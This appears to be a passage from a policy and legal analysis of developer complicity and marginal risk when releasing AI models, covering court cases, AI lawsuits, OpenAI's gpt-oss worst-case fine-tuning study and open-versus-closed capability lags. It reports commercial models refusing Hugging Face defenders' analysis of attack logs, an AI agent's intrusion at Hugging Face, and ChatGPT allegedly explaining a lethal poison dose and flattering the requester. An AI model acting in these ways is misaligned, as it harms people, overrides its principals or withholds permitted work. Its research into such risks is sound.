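Any developer of a popular model knows that somebody will use it to cheat or steal, but very few know that a particular customer is about to poison someone. "They knew" could mean either, so anyone who accuses a developer of knowing about misuse has to specify what it knew (a general danger, a type of crime or a planned act), about whom, by what date and with how much certainty. The claim that "the company knew its model was dangerous" is almost impossible to check, but a court can check whether, nine days before release, the head of safety read a test report showing that the model could break into unfamiliar computer systems without help.

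Whether releasing open weights counts as knowing assistance usually depends on what the developer knew on the day of release. What the developer learns later may affect its updates and its next model, but it cannot turn the original release into knowing assistance.

### Near certainty about nobody in particular

Suppose a million people download a model, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing a serious crime with it. The chance of at least one such crime is about 99.995% by the formula used earlier, and the developer should expect around ten criminals. Yet the developer knows of no particular crime, and it can be 99.999% sure that any given downloader won't commit one.

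Developers rarely know the rate of misuse well, and the chance of at least one crime depends heavily on it. That chance falls to 63% if one user in a million misuses the model, and to about 10% if one in ten million does. A developer can therefore be practically certain that common crimes such as fraud will occur, while having only a rough probability for a rare catastrophe.

The developer could not easily identify the criminals by vetting users. If about ten in a million users were criminals, a check that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everybody else would flag about ten criminals and 10,000 honest people. About 999 of every 1,000 people flagged would be harmless.

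There is a good case for calling it knowledge when a developer is sure that somebody will misuse its model but can't say who. Someone who puts a poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf doesn't know who will buy it, but he knows he will poison somebody. The developer's ignorance is also partly its own choice, since it released the model in a way that doesn't require users to identify themselves. If only knowledge of particular crimes counted, a supplier could reduce its responsibility by finding more customers and learning less about each.

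But the poisoned bottle has no honest use, and it harms people without anyone else deciding to commit a crime. A construction company that builds towers for fifty years can be sure that some workers will die, but nobody calls it a killer if its sites are as safe as they reasonably can be. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* advises courts to treat near certainty as intent only where the defendant knows that a particular person, or someone in a small local group, will suffer the harm. Knowledge also matters because people can act on it. A shopkeeper who knows which customer is a thief can turn him away, but this developer could act only by restricting the model for everyone, including the 999,990 people who would do nothing wrong. US courts have tended to take a similar view, as in *Taamneh* and *Cox*.

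The developer in this example knows the crime rate but not of any specific crime. Knowing the rate means it can't claim to be surprised when crimes occur, and it must weigh the expected harm before release. But this knowledge seems too little to make the developer a party to any one of the ten crimes.

### Frans van Anraat and one buyer

Between 1984 and 1988 the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat bought large quantities of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. The chemical has civilian uses, such as dyeing textiles, but it is also a key ingredient of mustard gas. Saddam Hussein's government used the gas against Iranian soldiers and civilians and against Kurds in northern Iraq, killing thousands. After 1984 van Anraat was the government's only supplier of the chemical, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public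 Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and gave him the maximum sentence of 15 years. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* quotes the presiding judge, who refused to let him argue that the attacks would have happened anyway. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2007 and raised the sentence to 17 years. It reasoned that van Anraat was aware that Iraq made mustard gas from his deliveries, was fighting a long war and had already used the gas, so he knew that Iraq would use it again in the ordinary course of events. His help did not have to be indispensable, as long as it made the crimes easier to commit. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but took six months off the sentence because the case had lasted so long.

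Both lower courts acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide, since a supplier can know that his buyer will gas people in a war without knowing that the buyer means to destroy an ethnic group. The trial court found no proof that he knew at the time that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population (International Crimes Database). It said that the materials had reached Iraq before the mass attack on Kurdish villagers (Taipei Times, 2005). The appeal court acquitted him on significantly different grounds (van der Wilt, 2008, *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*). Some international tribunals require an accomplice to know of the perpetrator's genocidal intent, while Dutch law requires only that he knowingly accept a reasonable chance of the result. The evidence did not meet even the Dutch test, so the judges did not choose between the two.

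JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that the Supreme Court inferred his intent partly from the fact that he remained Iraq's sole supplier after a 1988 gas attack killed 5,000 people. Each delivery was a separate decision, and he knew more each time. The Supreme Court's inference is consistent with the trial court's finding if the gas used in that attack came from his earlier deliveries and he kept supplying Iraq afterwards.

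An API operator that keeps serving a customer after learning what the customer is doing is in a similar position, as is a developer that delivers a model to one ministry and then keeps improving it. An open release is different because it is a single act with no buyer to observe. Whether the Dutch test covers it may depend on which probability counts. The chance that somebody will misuse a popular model is close to 100%, but the chance that any one recipient will do so may be 0.001%. The judges did not have to decide which figure matters, because van Anraat had only one buyer.

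### Rice v. Paladin and 13,000 strangers

In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry to get the $2 million that Trevor had received in a settlement for his injuries. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, by mail order from Paladin Enterprises the year before, and he followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

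Paladin asked the court to rule in its favor on free-speech grounds without a trial. For that motion only, it conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it knew and intended that they would use it to plan murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also aimed to sell to crime writers, the police and people who read about murder for entertainment. Both sides agreed that Paladin had sold about 13,000 copies and had no specific knowledge that Perry or his employer was planning a crime.

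The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but a federal appeals court reversed. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Luttig (1997) held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher whose specific purpose is to help people commit crimes, even if it sells to a wide audience. Paladin argued that "intended" in its concession meant only "knew", but Luttig rejected that reading. He thought that even without the concession, a jury could infer intent from the book's declared purpose, its promotion of murder, Paladin's marketing and the lack of any genuine lawful use. A jury could even find that Paladin had in effect sold the book only to murderers and would-be murderers, which would be legally the same as handing it to someone known to be interested in killing.

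Luttig assumed, however, that "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of possible misuse could not make publishers liable for instructions for activities that are lawful in at least some circumstances. Fagan (2000), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, proposes that courts should require actual intent to assist crime. The case never reached a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear it, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a trial, and Paladin withdrew the book, according to IBPA's *First Amendment takes a hit in Paladin Press case*.

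On this reasoning, a developer that tuned a model for extortion and advertised it to extortionists could not defend itself by saying that it never learned their names. The decision is much more favourable to a developer that releases an ordinary open model without criminal purpose, knowing only that some share of users will misuse it. Still, Luttig's assumption rests on free-speech law, and courts have not settled how far that law protects model weights. He also left the families' claims of negligence and strict liability (which requires no fault) for the trial court to decide.

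Van Anraat was convicted because of what he knew about his buyer, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he wanted people gassed. Paladin knew nothing about Perry, but its admitted purpose was enough to send the case to trial. The developer of an ordinary open model normally has neither that knowledge nor that purpose.

### Evidence in AI cases

Courts usually have to reconstruct what a company knew from its records. Four kinds are likely to matter most when somebody misuses a model.

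| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | What the developer knew the model could do, and when | Whether anyone would use the ability, and who |
| Red-team reports, by people who try to defeat the safeguards | That the developer knew of ways around the safeguards | How many users would find or try them |
| Warnings from researchers, police or customers | That somebody told the developer about a danger on a known date | Whether the warning was credible and reached anyone who could act on it |
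| Misuse of earlier versions | That people really do commit this crime with such models, and perhaps how often | Whether the new version makes the crime easier or harder |

These kinds of evidence are stronger in combination. A test showing that a model can write convincing blackmail messages is stronger evidence of what the developer knew if criminals used the model's predecessor for blackmail. The claim that Stability AI loosened its restrictions after users complained would bear on what the company knew when it released later models. Records can also help a developer, because a serious test that found no dangerous ability is good evidence that the developer did not know of one.

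Repeated warnings about a danger make it hard to deny knowing about it. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbour. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. There had also been about 30 incidents in which the dogs threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's Supreme Court later held that the charge requires awareness of endangering another person's life. In a case against Ford over a Pinto fuel-tank fire that killed three people, prosecutors argued that executives knew of the defect and chose to save money, but an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide. Both cases were prosecutions for causing death directly, so they help to show what counts as awareness of a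 danger, but they do not show that awareness is enough for complicity.

### How API operators learn about particular users

An API operator starts with the same statistical knowledge as a developer that publishes weights, but its computers also receive every user's messages. Receiving a message doesn't mean the company knows what it says. The company usually gains specific knowledge in stages: software flags a conversation, an employee reads it and judges how serious it is, and someone with authority decides what to do. If the company keeps records of each stage, a plaintiff can use them to establish how much it knew by the day of the crime.

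The fullest example so far is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence, and the company had closed the account in June 2025 without notifying the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the shooter got around the ban by opening a second account.

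Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the provincial government have brought 41 lawsuits in federal court in California. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI has said it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Some survivors also allege that the company knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

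OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. No court is known to have ruled on liability.

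The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs could settle much of the dispute about what OpenAI knew. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company has since lost an attempt to keep them secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

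It is undisputed that OpenAI had singled out the account about eight months before the attack, so it knew far more about the shooter than Paladin knew about Perry. It is less clear that OpenAI knew of a planned crime, since a user can write about shooting people without having chosen a place or a date. How certain it was is also disputed. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but that doesn't settle whose judgement counts when reviewers and their superiors disagree. Knowledge about one account also doesn't automatically extend to a second, unless the company realised that both belonged to the same person.

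The plaintiffs' allegations about the first account, even if all proven, would show a failure to warn rather than knowing assistance, because OpenAI had stopped serving that account. The suits therefore plead negligence, which requires the plaintiffs to prove that OpenAI owed them a duty of care.

In *Gates v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court on 5 November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, according to the Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. She allegedly asked about a toxic plant on the pretext that her husband might use it on her, and the chatbot explained what dose could kill and how to hide it. When she asked whether an autopsy would detect the poison, it allegedly told her that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

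Prosecutors charged the wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence, so nobody has proved that there was a crime to assist. OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police. Nothing reported suggests that any employee had seen the conversations before the alleged poisoning. If none had, Gates would struggle to prove that OpenAI knew of the plan, but he could still argue that its safeguards should have detected it. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that he accuses the company of putting engagement before safety. Plaintiffs in suits like these mostly rely on negligence or product liability, which do not require proof that the company knew about a particular user's plan.

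Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts this as the tenth homicide in less than two years that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting. Accusations can put a company on notice only if they come before the alleged misuse. The suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. In September 2025, Gates, the plaintiff, found the handwritten note that made him suspicious. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, for example, happened five months later, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew when his wife was using the model.

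### Skipped tests and wilful blindness

A knowledge standard can reward companies for knowing less, since much of this evidence would not exist if they didn't test their models, monitor their users and keep records. If OpenAI had never reviewed the shooter's account, the plaintiffs would have no reviewers' advice to cite.

Courts usually deal with this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which lets them treat people who deliberately avoid the facts as if they knew them. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court treated this as knowledge of the patent, but it refused to extend the doctrine to defendants who were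 only reckless or negligent.

A developer is wilfully blind if, for example, early tests suggest its model could help people make a dangerous pathogen and an executive cancels the full test so that nobody will have to report the result. Wilful blindness would be much harder to prove if the team skipped the test because it was short of time or thought such tests a waste of money. A developer that never considered the danger would not meet either condition for wilful blindness.

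Courts can apply the same idea to monitoring. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the file-sharing service Aimster could not avoid knowledge of what its users were copying by encrypting their traffic. Since *Cox*, knowledge alone has not been enough for liability in copyright cases, but deliberate ignorance could still matter under other laws. A provider that keeps no logs may, however, have a better reason than Aimster did, such as serving hospitals that need confidentiality.

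Wilful blindness also lets a court impute only knowledge of the fact that the defendant avoided learning. A skipped capability test would have shown what the model can do, but not who would misuse it. Even if a court treats the developer as having run the test, the developer has only general knowledge, which is not enough under a purpose standard and may not be enough under a knowledge standard.

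Negligence law covers some of the cases that wilful blindness misses, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have discovered. Developers then gain less by not looking for dangers. In judging moral blame, it also makes sense to hold a bad test result against a developer only if it failed to respond properly. A developer that finds a danger and fixes it before release should be better off than one that never tested, and this requires consequences for failing to test.

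## Measuring how much the release contributes

A developer can be certain that criminals will use its model and still contribute very little to their crimes. A fraudster who asks a model to correct his spelling gets less help than one who has it research a thousand victims and write to each of them. Courts and policymakers assess this help differently. A court asks whether the model helped with a crime that took place, while someone deciding whether to release it needs to know how much less crime there would be without the release.

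### Substantial contribution

In Alabama in 1892, several brothers set out to kill a man named Ross, and somebody telegraphed a warning to the town he was fleeing to. A local judge named Tally, who had married into the brothers' family, telegraphed the operator there to say nothing. The operator did not deliver the warning in time, and the brothers killed Ross. In 1894, Alabama's Supreme Court treated Tally as an accomplice because he had made the killing easier by taking away one of Ross's chances of escape. The court did not require proof that the warning would have saved him.

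Most courts do not require proof that the crime would have failed without the help, a test called but-for causation. The Yugoslavia tribunal in *Furundžija* required the help to have a substantial effect on the crime, but did not require the crime to depend on it. In *Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court said that prosecutors need not prove that the help affected the outcome. A but-for test would produce strange results. If two dealers would each have sold a killer the same knife, the one who made the sale would go free because the killer could have bought it from the other.

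No court has set a numerical threshold for "substantial" assistance. US judges in civil cases often use six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman who kept the books for her partner's burglary business had to pay damages for a murder he committed during a burglary. The factors are the nature of the wrong, the amount and kind of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted. A developer that publishes weights is not present at the crime and has no relationship with the criminal, so a plaintiff would have to rely heavily on the amount of help. That amount varies from crime to crime, even with the same model, and is hard to prove because any records of what the model did are on the criminal's computer.

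### Marginal risk

Policymakers mostly measure a release's contribution by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess marginal risk for a particular kind of misuse. An assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete.

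"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but the models let unskilled users make them of specific people. In early 2024, the paper rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had good tools and no criminals were known to have used open models this way. Models have since become far better at hacking, so that rating is out of date.

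A simple formula shows what an assessor has to estimate:

**Added harm = attempts per year × years until an equal model is available × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success**

As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 200 times a year, and 3% of attempts succeed with the model and 2% without it. Suppose also that another equally capable model will be available in six months. Criminals will make 100 attempts in that time, and three will succeed instead of two, so the release adds one successful attack even though the model assists in all three.

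Complicity depends on the three successful attacks that the model assisted. A court need not determine which of those attackers would have failed without the model, and nobody could determine that anyway. For policy, the relevant number is the one attack that the model added. The gap between the two numbers also grows over time. If criminals keep using the model for two years, it will have assisted 12 successful attacks but still added only one, because after six months they could have used the other model.

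The result is sensitive to the inputs, as the following invented variations show.

| Change to the example | Successes assisted in six months | Successes added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| An equal model appears after one month | 3 | About 0.2 |
| Only 0.5% of attempts succeed without the model | 3 | 2.5 |
| The release also raises attempts from 200 to 300 a year | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The last row departs from the formula, which holds the number of attempts fixed. A model can lead people to attempt crimes they would not otherwise have tried, and existing criminals to try more often. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures this as "volume uplift", the number of attackers times the attempts each makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Its simulations generally predicted more attacks with AI, though fewer by the most capable spies.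 An assessor who looks only at success rates will miss this effect, which may be the largest for crimes that need little skill, such as fraud.

The success rate without the model is often the hardest input to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, and then estimating what the models add. This works better for ransomware than for biological attacks, which have had very few victims. Assessors also need to agree on what "without the model" means, since attackers might otherwise use a search engine, an older open model or a closed model whose safeguards they have to get around. Tse and colleagues concede that most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

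For rare catastrophes, the inputs are little better than guesses. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post about biological weapons, estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. The figure comes mainly from adding "somewhat more than 0.1%" to the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. Adding exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires adding about 0.3% or assuming a worse pandemic. The estimate, which the post acknowledges is very uncertain, is for having any such model in public circulation, and a second model of the same ability would add far fewer deaths.

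### "Someone else would supply it anyway"

Arms exporters often use this defence. The Dutch government, for example, argued that if it stopped exporting fighter-jet parts to Israel, the United States would deliver them anyway. A Lawfare column makes a similar point about AI and hacking. It agrees with Western intelligence agencies that "the genie is out of the bottle" because freely available models are already very useful to attackers.

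The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons, arguing that somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover thought that if the outcome is the same either way, a person who judges acts by their consequences has little reason to object. But he doubted that the outcome is often the same, because a refusal may encourage other people to refuse, and each person who accepts makes the work look more respectable.

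Bernard Williams had described a similar chemist two years earlier, and argued that consequences are not all that matters, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. On this view, a developer may be wrong to arm a criminal even if a rival would have done so a day later. Glover was suspicious of refusals that keep a person's hands clean and help nobody. His suspicion seems right for policy, where the victims matter more than the developer's conscience, but it is less convincing about blame. We blame people for what they did, so we blame a dealer for selling a knife to a criminal even if another dealer would have sold it.

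The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin explain in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) how a replaceable helper can still be complicit. They require only that the help could have been essential in some reasonably likely course of events. A dealer meets this condition even with a competitor next door, because the competitor might have been out of stock or refused to sell. How much blame the dealer deserves depends on how bad the crime was, how freely and knowingly he acted, how much he contributed and whether he shared the criminal's purpose. Being easy to replace can reduce his blame by making his contribution less central, but does not eliminate it.

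Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity is sometimes the right choice. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid workers fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, knowing that the killers took some of the supplies. The workers contributed to a wrong, but some had good reason to stay. A developer might similarly admit that its model will help criminals and argue that the benefits justify the release. That would be more honest than claiming to have contributed nothing.

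As a matter of policy, the defence that criminals could have used another model can be sound if the facts support it. It is stronger for models than for weapons, since every extra shipment of a chemical lets the buyer make more gas, whereas a second model of equal ability adds almost nothing once criminals can copy the first. But the other model must be available or at least have a credible release date, and its terms of access must be similar. A criminal who cannot get past a closed model's monitoring cannot use it as a substitute, even if it is more capable. The developer must also not be the reason for the rival's release. If two companies each publish because they expect the other to, each can claim that its release added little, although neither model would be public if both had held back.

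### The compounding problem

Suppose ten developers release open models one after another, each raising attackers' success rate by half a percentage point, so that it climbs from 1% to 6%. Criminals make 100 attempts after each release before the next one arrives. (These figures are invented too.) Each developer can truthfully say that its model added half a success, because a better one soon replaced it. Those claims add up to five extra successes. But compared with no releases at all, the ten releases led to 0.5 extra successes after the first, 1 after the second, and so on up to 5 after the tenth, for a total of 27.5. The formula is correct for each developer, but the ten claims together omit 22.5 of the extra successes.

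In a well-known parallel from Glover's paper, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat a hundred beans each, and every bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the next raid, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Dividing the 27.5 successes equally among the ten developers would make each responsible for 2.75 instead of 0.5.

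Dividing the harm this way is fairer for judging blame, but a developer deciding what to do next cannot undo its competitors' releases. It can avoid misleading itself by reporting two comparisons, one with the best model criminals can already get and one with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available before any of the recent releases. A regulator should pay more attention to the second comparison, because a regulator can influence all ten developers.

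Tse and colleagues propose basing the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only "lighter-touch measures". This makes the compounding problem worse, because the best closed models keep improving. A model could be well below them and still be far more dangerous than any model criminals can already download. Next year's open models could qualify for the lighter measures despite having abilities that would cause widespread alarm today.

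### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous others could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers of earlier open models had mostly measured how often the published version refused dangerous requests, although a determined attacker can retrain it. They therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch.

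The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions while browsing the web. They used public and internal datasets, along with laboratory protocols containing errors they had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on easier competition puzzles and tested it on professional ones and five simulated networks.

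Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 without refusals. On four internal biology tests, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model on these tests, with a clear lead on a new troubleshooting test, but it was level with or only slightly ahead of others on the remaining three. On tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model. It scored below o3 on hacking tests. They concluded that the release posed "minimal marginal risk" compared with existing open models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

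The study's method is still a good example to follow because it tested what an attacker could make of the weights and compared the result with real alternatives. Part of the comparison was deliberately unfavourable to gpt-oss, since the rival models were not retrained in the same way. But test scores are only a proxy for one part of the formula, the difference in success rates. A lead of 4 points on a virology test might mean no additional attacks or several. The study did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and it compared gpt-oss only with the latest models, so it could not detect compounding. Its reassuring results apply to a model from 2025. Current open models are much more capable, and their developers would have to repeat the study.

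### How far open models trail closed ones

Several organisations have measured how long open models take to match the best closed ones. A company thinking of publishing a leading closed model can use this lag as a rough estimate of how many years it will be until an equal model is available.

The most detailed measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst could solve to ones requiring an expert. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. The institute also ran models through simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that would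 take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model just under seven months older. Overall, the open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and a model might stall through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The lower prices could allow more attempts.

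Other measurements are broadly similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research, using 291 hacking tasks, put open models' lag at about 5.7 months. It also found that the length of task the best models can handle has been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best models could. The research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed in general ability by an average of four months since January.

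The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That is longer than AISI's estimate for short tasks, but the methods differ too much to tell whether the lag has grown. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the competing developer Anthropic, instead compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. If Barry is right, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview overall, though both can build complete attacks unaided. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the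 security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

In the invented example, a lag of four months gives about 0.7 added successes and a lag of seven months about 1.2, so the uncertainty about the lag matters less than the uncertainty about success rates. A bigger problem is that this lag measures a release's contribution for only some developers. If a company publishes the best open model but not the best model overall, its contribution depends on how soon another *open* model will match it, which might take weeks or a year. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open model at its release but remained well behind the best closed American ones. Its release added little compared with what closed models could already do, but criminals who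 could not get past those models' safeguards may have gained a good deal.

Testing what a model can do does not by itself show how much risk its release adds. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could study a published fix for the Firefox browser and build an attack on users who had not yet received it, for about $1,000 of computing. This is alarming, but the risk added by releasing the model depends on what the same attack would have cost a criminal using the next best tool.

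### Whom withholding delays

The formula uses a single date for when all attackers can get an equal model. But a foreign intelligence service may steal a withheld model or build its own long before a petty criminal can find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) therefore models sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders separately.

In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate λ per year. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*), so a release that gives the group a capability worth *q* adds *q* × *e*^(−λ*t*) to the group's expected capability at that time. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute,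 so if the model were equally useful to both, a release would add more to the defenders' expected capability than to the attackers'.

That result depends on the model being about equally useful to both groups. In an example from Commey, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much out of the model, so the release helps the attackers more. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value. The argument that someone else would supply the model anyway may therefore hold only for spies.

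Commey compared four policies: keeping the model under the developer's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving it to defenders first in 31.3%, keeping control in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Keeping control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

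So the model cannot tell a developer whether to publish, but it does identify what the developer would need to measure. Commey lists six unknowns:

- how long sophisticated attackers take to find an adequate substitute
- how long defenders take, and what it costs them
- how long defenders need to turn access into working protection
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
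- how much extra defence comes from wider access, and whether it is cheaper to attack or to protect
- how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work

AISI's lag provides none of these because it is based on when a comparable model appears, not when a particular group can use it.

### Subtracting defenders' gains

If a release helps defenders, policymakers should subtract the harm it helps them prevent from the harm it adds. In the invented example, better defences might reduce attackers' success rate with the model from 3% to 2.5%, which would halve the added harm. If they reduced it below 2%, the release would prevent more attacks than it caused. Defenders may also stop attackers who never use the model, a benefit that the formula omits. A court deciding on complicity would not make this subtraction, because preventing some crimes does not excuse assisting another.

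The best-known example of a benefit from open weights followed a 2026 break-in by an AI agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Commey, OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack code. They finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. The case doesn't show how often such refusals happen or how much longer the work would have taken without that model.

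People draw different conclusions from the case. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* adds that defenders must guard every way in when an attacker needs only one, and cites early polling in which experts tended to expect attackers to benefit more, at least at first.

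Larger numbers are available for closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with restricted access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. This shows that capable models can help defenders, but these defenders did not need open weights. Finding a flaw also doesn't prevent an attack until the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Before users install it, a published fix can even show attackers where to look, as happened in the Firefox experiment.

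The benefit to defenders is real but largely unmeasured. A developer that relies on it should name the defenders and say what the weights will let them do that an API would not. It should also estimate the harm prevented as a range, which on present evidence should include zero.

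## Deciding whether the risk is overriding

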